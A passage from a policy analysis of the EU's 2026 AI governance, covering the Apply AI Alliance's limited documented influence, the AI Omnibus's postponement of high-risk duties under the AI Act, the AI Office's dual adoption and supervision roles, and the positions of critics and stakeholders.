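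The blueprint covers many of the same sectors as the Alliance, including healthcare, transport, farming, defence and manufacturing. It is based on consultations with businesses, policymakers and civil society organisations in several EU countries, and there is no sign that the Alliance was involved. Some companies may have contributed to both the consultations and the Alliance. But a firm that wanted to influence the Commission's plans in 2026 would probably have done better to talk to the envoy than to wait for an Alliance workshop.

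Speed may be part of the reason. The Commission had planned the blueprint for March 2027 but brought it forward because AI was developing so quickly. Snabe says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). With one workshop per sector each year, the Alliance would complete one round of consultation in that time, or two at most.

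The think tank CEPS offers another route, for a fee. Its Task Force on the Apply AI Strategy runs from June 2026 to February 2027, with separate tracks for healthcare and pharmaceuticals, cars and transport, and the public sector. CEPS planned nine working sessions by the end of December, followed by drafting, review by members, and a final report in February. Its team does the research and writes the report, while the participating organisations contribute expertise and appear as co-authors.

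CEPS wants its recommendations to feed into the Alliance, but does not describe an agreed channel for this in its announcement. It could post the report on the Alliance's platform, as any member can. The Task Force will name the organisations behind its recommendations, which the Commission has not done for the Alliance's workshops. Those organisations will have paid to take part, so small firms and patients' groups may be missing from the list.

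### Measures with a link to the Alliance

The Commission has meanwhile carried out parts of the Strategy. In February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a large open-source model. It later chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, whose model is to have more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable values in an AI system) and work in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. In April the Commission published a report on AI in public administrations, according to Interoperable Europe's *New EU reports mark one year of the AI Continent Action Plan* (2026). By then it had also earmarked EUR 1 billion for funding calls and begun work on the network of screening centres, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles.

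As of early December 2026, no published measure has a documented link to input from the Alliance. The competition, the funding and the screening centres were already in the Strategy on the day the Alliance opened, before members could have suggested them. The Commission has not credited the Alliance with the report on public administrations either. Officials may have used members' posts or conversations without recording it.

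## The AI Act, the AI Omnibus and the dispute over adoption and safety

The Commission set up the Alliance through a policy paper, not the AI Act, and could change the Alliance's rules or close it without a vote in the Parliament or the Council. The Alliance has no power to enforce the Act. A member who thinks a company is breaking the Act can write about it on the Alliance's platform, but has to take a formal complaint to a supervisory authority.

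### Advisory bodies under the AI Act

Besides the AI Board, the AI Act set up its own advisory forum for stakeholders and a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel helps the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, and can warn the office about models that might cause large-scale harm.

The advisory forum is the closest legal equivalent to the Alliance. Article 67 of the Act requires the Commission to balance commercial and non-commercial interests when it appoints members, who must include small firms, civil society and academics. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. It is far less open than the Alliance because only appointed members can take part, but the law guarantees them a balanced membership, which participants in the Alliance's workshops lack.

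The Commission also has the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that helps organisations prepare for the AI Act. In the Strategy, the Commission calls the Pact "a key channel of communication with stakeholders on regulatory issues". According to the Commission's *AI Act* web page, the Pact is open to developers and users of AI "from Europe and beyond". A company headquartered in Boston could therefore use the Pact, even though it could not enter the Stakeholders' Catalogue.

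The Commission promises that input from the Pact and the Alliance will be complementary, but doesn't explain how it will separate them. That could be difficult because some problems involve both adoption and regulation. For example, a hospital might put off buying a diagnostic tool because it can't work out its duties under the AI Act.

### The two roles of the AI Office

The AI Office receives the Alliance's input on adoption and also supervises general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, expanded this supervisory role. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for many AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It is also responsible for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, and impose fines. National authorities remain responsible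 for some areas, including AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

If a French company developed a language model and used it in a tool that sorts job applications, the AI Office would supervise both. The company could also enter the Catalogue, attend a workshop and complain that the Act's documentation duties are slowing its sales. The AI Office would receive the complaint as input on adoption.

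Officials who hear where companies get stuck can write clearer guidance, but a supervisor may also start to see the duties it enforces mainly as obstacles. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the Alliance's published procedure does not separate the two roles.

### Help with complying with the AI Act

The European Commission's Strategy reports that uncertainty and a lack of guidance are the biggest obstacles to implementing the AI Act, and that they slow AI adoption. The Commission's response includes the AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions and offers an online tool for checking which duties apply. The Service Desk was already running when the Strategy came out, and the Commission still directs questions about the Act to the Service Desk's website.

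The Commission promised to prioritise guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, a category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, such as sorting job applications or assisting in surgery. The AI Act required these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but they were still in draft in late July, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

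The Commission also promised guidelines on how the Act fits with other EU laws. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for the guidelines on combining the Act's risk and quality checks with those under product safety law.

### The AI Omnibus, November 2025 to July 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, six weeks after the Strategy. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued that companies could not prepare properly because technical standards and guidance were late and many countries had not appointed their authorities. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it had confirmed that such support was available, or on a fixed final date if it never did.

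The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

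The table compares the earlier rules with the proposal and with the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| | AI Act before the Omnibus | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
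| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission confirms that support is ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure it as best they can | No duty on companies; the Commission and member states encourage it | Companies must support it, without guaranteeing any particular level |
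| Systems in high-risk areas that the developer considers exempt | Developer must register them | No registration | Registration with less information |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI that produces intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

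The Parliament and the Council turned the Commission's final dates into fixed ones. Companies can plan for fixed dates more easily, but the duties will now start even if the standards are late again.

Other changes reduce companies' duties permanently. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger people. It takes machinery out of the main high-risk rules, but the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

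The postponement will also have effects after 2028. The Porto firm's hospital software would probably count as a medical device, so the high-risk duties would apply to it from August 2028. If the software goes on sale before then and its design doesn't change significantly, the firm can keep selling it without meeting those duties. A longer postponement lets more products reach the market under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, which might cover sales to public hospitals.

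Even so, the National Law Review rightly warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the duties to tell people about certain uses of AI have applied since 2 August 2026. The new ban on intimate images goes further than the Commission's proposal, and the AI Office's new powers make enforcement against some of the largest companies more likely.

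### No documented link to the Alliance

The adopted law mentions the Alliance once, in recital 8, as a place to discuss AI literacy "with the wider community". A recital gives the reasons for a rule and creates no duties. The binding text, Article 4, gives tasks to companies, the European Commission, the member states and the AI Board, but none to the Alliance. The Commission's proposal already contained nearly the same sentence about the Alliance, so the mention was not added during the negotiations.

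The European Commission lists its public consultation on the Strategy, held from 9 April to 4 June 2025, among the sources for the Omnibus proposal. The consultation included questions about simplifying the digital rules. Together with consultations on cybersecurity and data, it drew 718 responses. All three ended before the Alliance existed.

A further call for evidence, which received 513 responses, closed on 14 October 2025, six days after the Alliance opened. The Commission does not mention the Alliance in its account of these consultations. In July 2026, the Commission announced the law's entry into force in its news section on the Alliance's website, which shows only that it uses the Alliance to spread news. Members may have posted opinions on the Omnibus during the negotiations, but there is no evidence that these changed the text.

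### Dignum's case against "AI first"

Virginia Dignum, who was one of the academics in the High-Level Expert Group, argues in *Apply AI* (2026) that an organisation should start with what she calls Question Zero: what it wants to achieve, for whom, and whether AI is the right means. In her view, the Commission's AI first policy wrongly starts from the technology. She acknowledges that the Commission mentions weighing benefits and risks, but argues that making AI the default leaves people with doubts to prove their case, when the organisation that wants to use AI should have to prove its own.

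Her examples are two government scandals. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by relying on a risk-scoring algorithm. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. Both show the danger of automating decisions that officials don't understand well enough. They are weaker evidence against an "AI first" policy, because neither government had one and Robodebt used simple income averaging, not AI.

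Dignum also criticises the draft agenda of the Apply AI Summit, which gave the AI Act, the workforce and safety one parallel session each. She welcomes "buy European" in principle, but argues that a system hosted in Europe can still leave users dependent on others if it runs on foreign infrastructure and users can't inspect the model. She wants public buyers to check who controls a system as well as where it comes from.

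She criticises the Strategy and the summit and does not discuss the Alliance, though her argument would also apply to workshops that took the use of AI for granted.

### The case for a forum on adoption

There are good answers to Dignum's criticism. An organisation that considers AI can still reject it, at least under the wording on the Commission's web page. Existing practice is also a default, and people rarely have to justify it. If a hospital never considers a tool that could detect cancer earlier, some patients may be worse off, and nobody has to explain why. An AI first policy could correct that bias without forcing anyone to buy anything.

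The AI Act also remains binding, whatever the Commission recommends in a policy paper. It requires developers of high-risk systems to show that their systems meet its requirements before selling them, which puts the burden of proof roughly where Dignum wants it.

A forum on adoption doesn't have to handle safety as well. The AI Act gives that work to the AI Office, national authorities and the scientific panel. A workshop on why farmers don't use AI may well be more useful if it keeps to that subject.

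The Omnibus weakened the argument that the AI Act addresses safety concerns about adoption. The Act's original bans, the rules for general-purpose models, data protection law and product safety law apply, but most of the duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission is therefore encouraging hospitals and public offices to adopt AI before some of the main safeguards for those uses are in place.

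In a reply to the European Economic and Social Committee, the European Commission (2026) wrote that the postponement "must remain clearly limited in time". The fixed dates in the adopted law are consistent with this, as long as the EU does not move them again.

### The Economic and Social Committee's conditions

The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other parts of civil society, adopted an opinion on the Strategy on 21 January 2026 by 212 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. The opinion backs the "AI first" policy as a way to strengthen European technology, and calls for it to be human-centred and to avoid reinforcing inequality. It also supports the Alliance and the AI Observatory. The Committee includes trade unionists and none of its members voted against the opinion, so the dispute over the Strategy is not simply between business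 and everyone else.

The Committee attached conditions to its support. It wants the social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions), civil society and small firms to have a formal role in designing and running the EU's AI bodies, including the Alliance. It also wants regular evaluation and public reporting. As of early December 2026, the Alliance's published rules gave none of these groups a formal role.

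The Committee also wants more protection for workers, including EU rules on algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks or assesses staff. It repeats its call for an EU framework on liability for harm from AI, after the withdrawal of a proposed directive on the subject.

At the same time, it finds the Strategy too slow in some respects. It asks for measures the Commission can introduce quickly, easier access to funding and lighter burdens on small firms. It also wants finance, tourism and e-commerce included early. Snabe, the envoy for industrial AI, has been even more impatient.

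These demands partly conflict, because formal consultation takes time. The Committee proposes keeping consultation structured and "time-efficient", without new administrative layers. That seems achievable, since a few reserved places at each workshop and a short public report would not delay the Commission much and would meet most of what the Committee asks of the Alliance.

### Consumer, labour and industry groups

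Other organisations criticised the Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, accuses the Commission of weakening existing standards under the guise of simplification. It rejects the claim that the changes are merely technical and therefore need no impact assessment.

The European Commission argued that it had no policy options to compare meaningfully. AK Europa has the better argument, because the Parliament and the Council found alternatives on AI literacy, registration and the timetable. The Commission did estimate the savings, at EUR 297.2 million to EUR 433.2 million.

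BEUC, the European consumer organisation that had criticised industry's weight in the expert group, also addressed the Omnibus in a consultation response, *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Industry wanted relief from the AI Act's timetable. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) calls for a pause so that legislators can examine, without deadline pressure, whether the Act works in practice and where it needs improvement. The association had already published detailed recommendations in June 2025, four months before the Alliance opened.

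These three papers show that the most intense conflict over adoption and safety in 2026 was about the law, where the outcome would bind companies. They should not be counted as judgements on the Alliance.

### Signs of a tilt in the Alliance

The Alliance's wording leans towards adoption. On the "About" page, the European Commission presents its work with stakeholders as a way to overcome "challenges that hinder AI adoption". Its examples include expense, missing skills and data that organisations can't use. The Commission doesn't ask workshop participants there to report harm from AI that is already in use. A patients' association could still raise such harm, but that would depart from the meeting's stated purpose.

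The European Commission's news items for members are more balanced. One encourages companies to sign a code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. Another begins with the point that adoption succeeds when it improves a public service, "not when it merely automates a task", which is close to Dignum's view.

She is right about the summit's draft agenda, but it is only modest evidence of a tilt towards adoption. Speakers could also have discussed safety in the sessions on healthcare or defence, and an event about applying AI will naturally spend most of its time on uses.

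Participation would be a better test, but nobody outside the Commission can apply it without attendance lists from the workshops.

In its proposal for the Omnibus, the European Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would require 53 full-time posts. It said it could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff, which leaves 38 to fill. Most of the new work is supervision, but it also includes a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under official guidance. The adopted law requires "adequate resources" for enforcement but doesn't specify how many posts, and it leaves funding to the EU's budget procedure.

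There seems to be no comparable figure for the staff who work on adoption, so it is impossible to tell which of its two roles the AI Office favours. But the estimate shows that the Commission planned to expand supervision while promoting AI. Whether the AI Office gets those 38 people will probably affect safety more than anything in the Alliance's rules.
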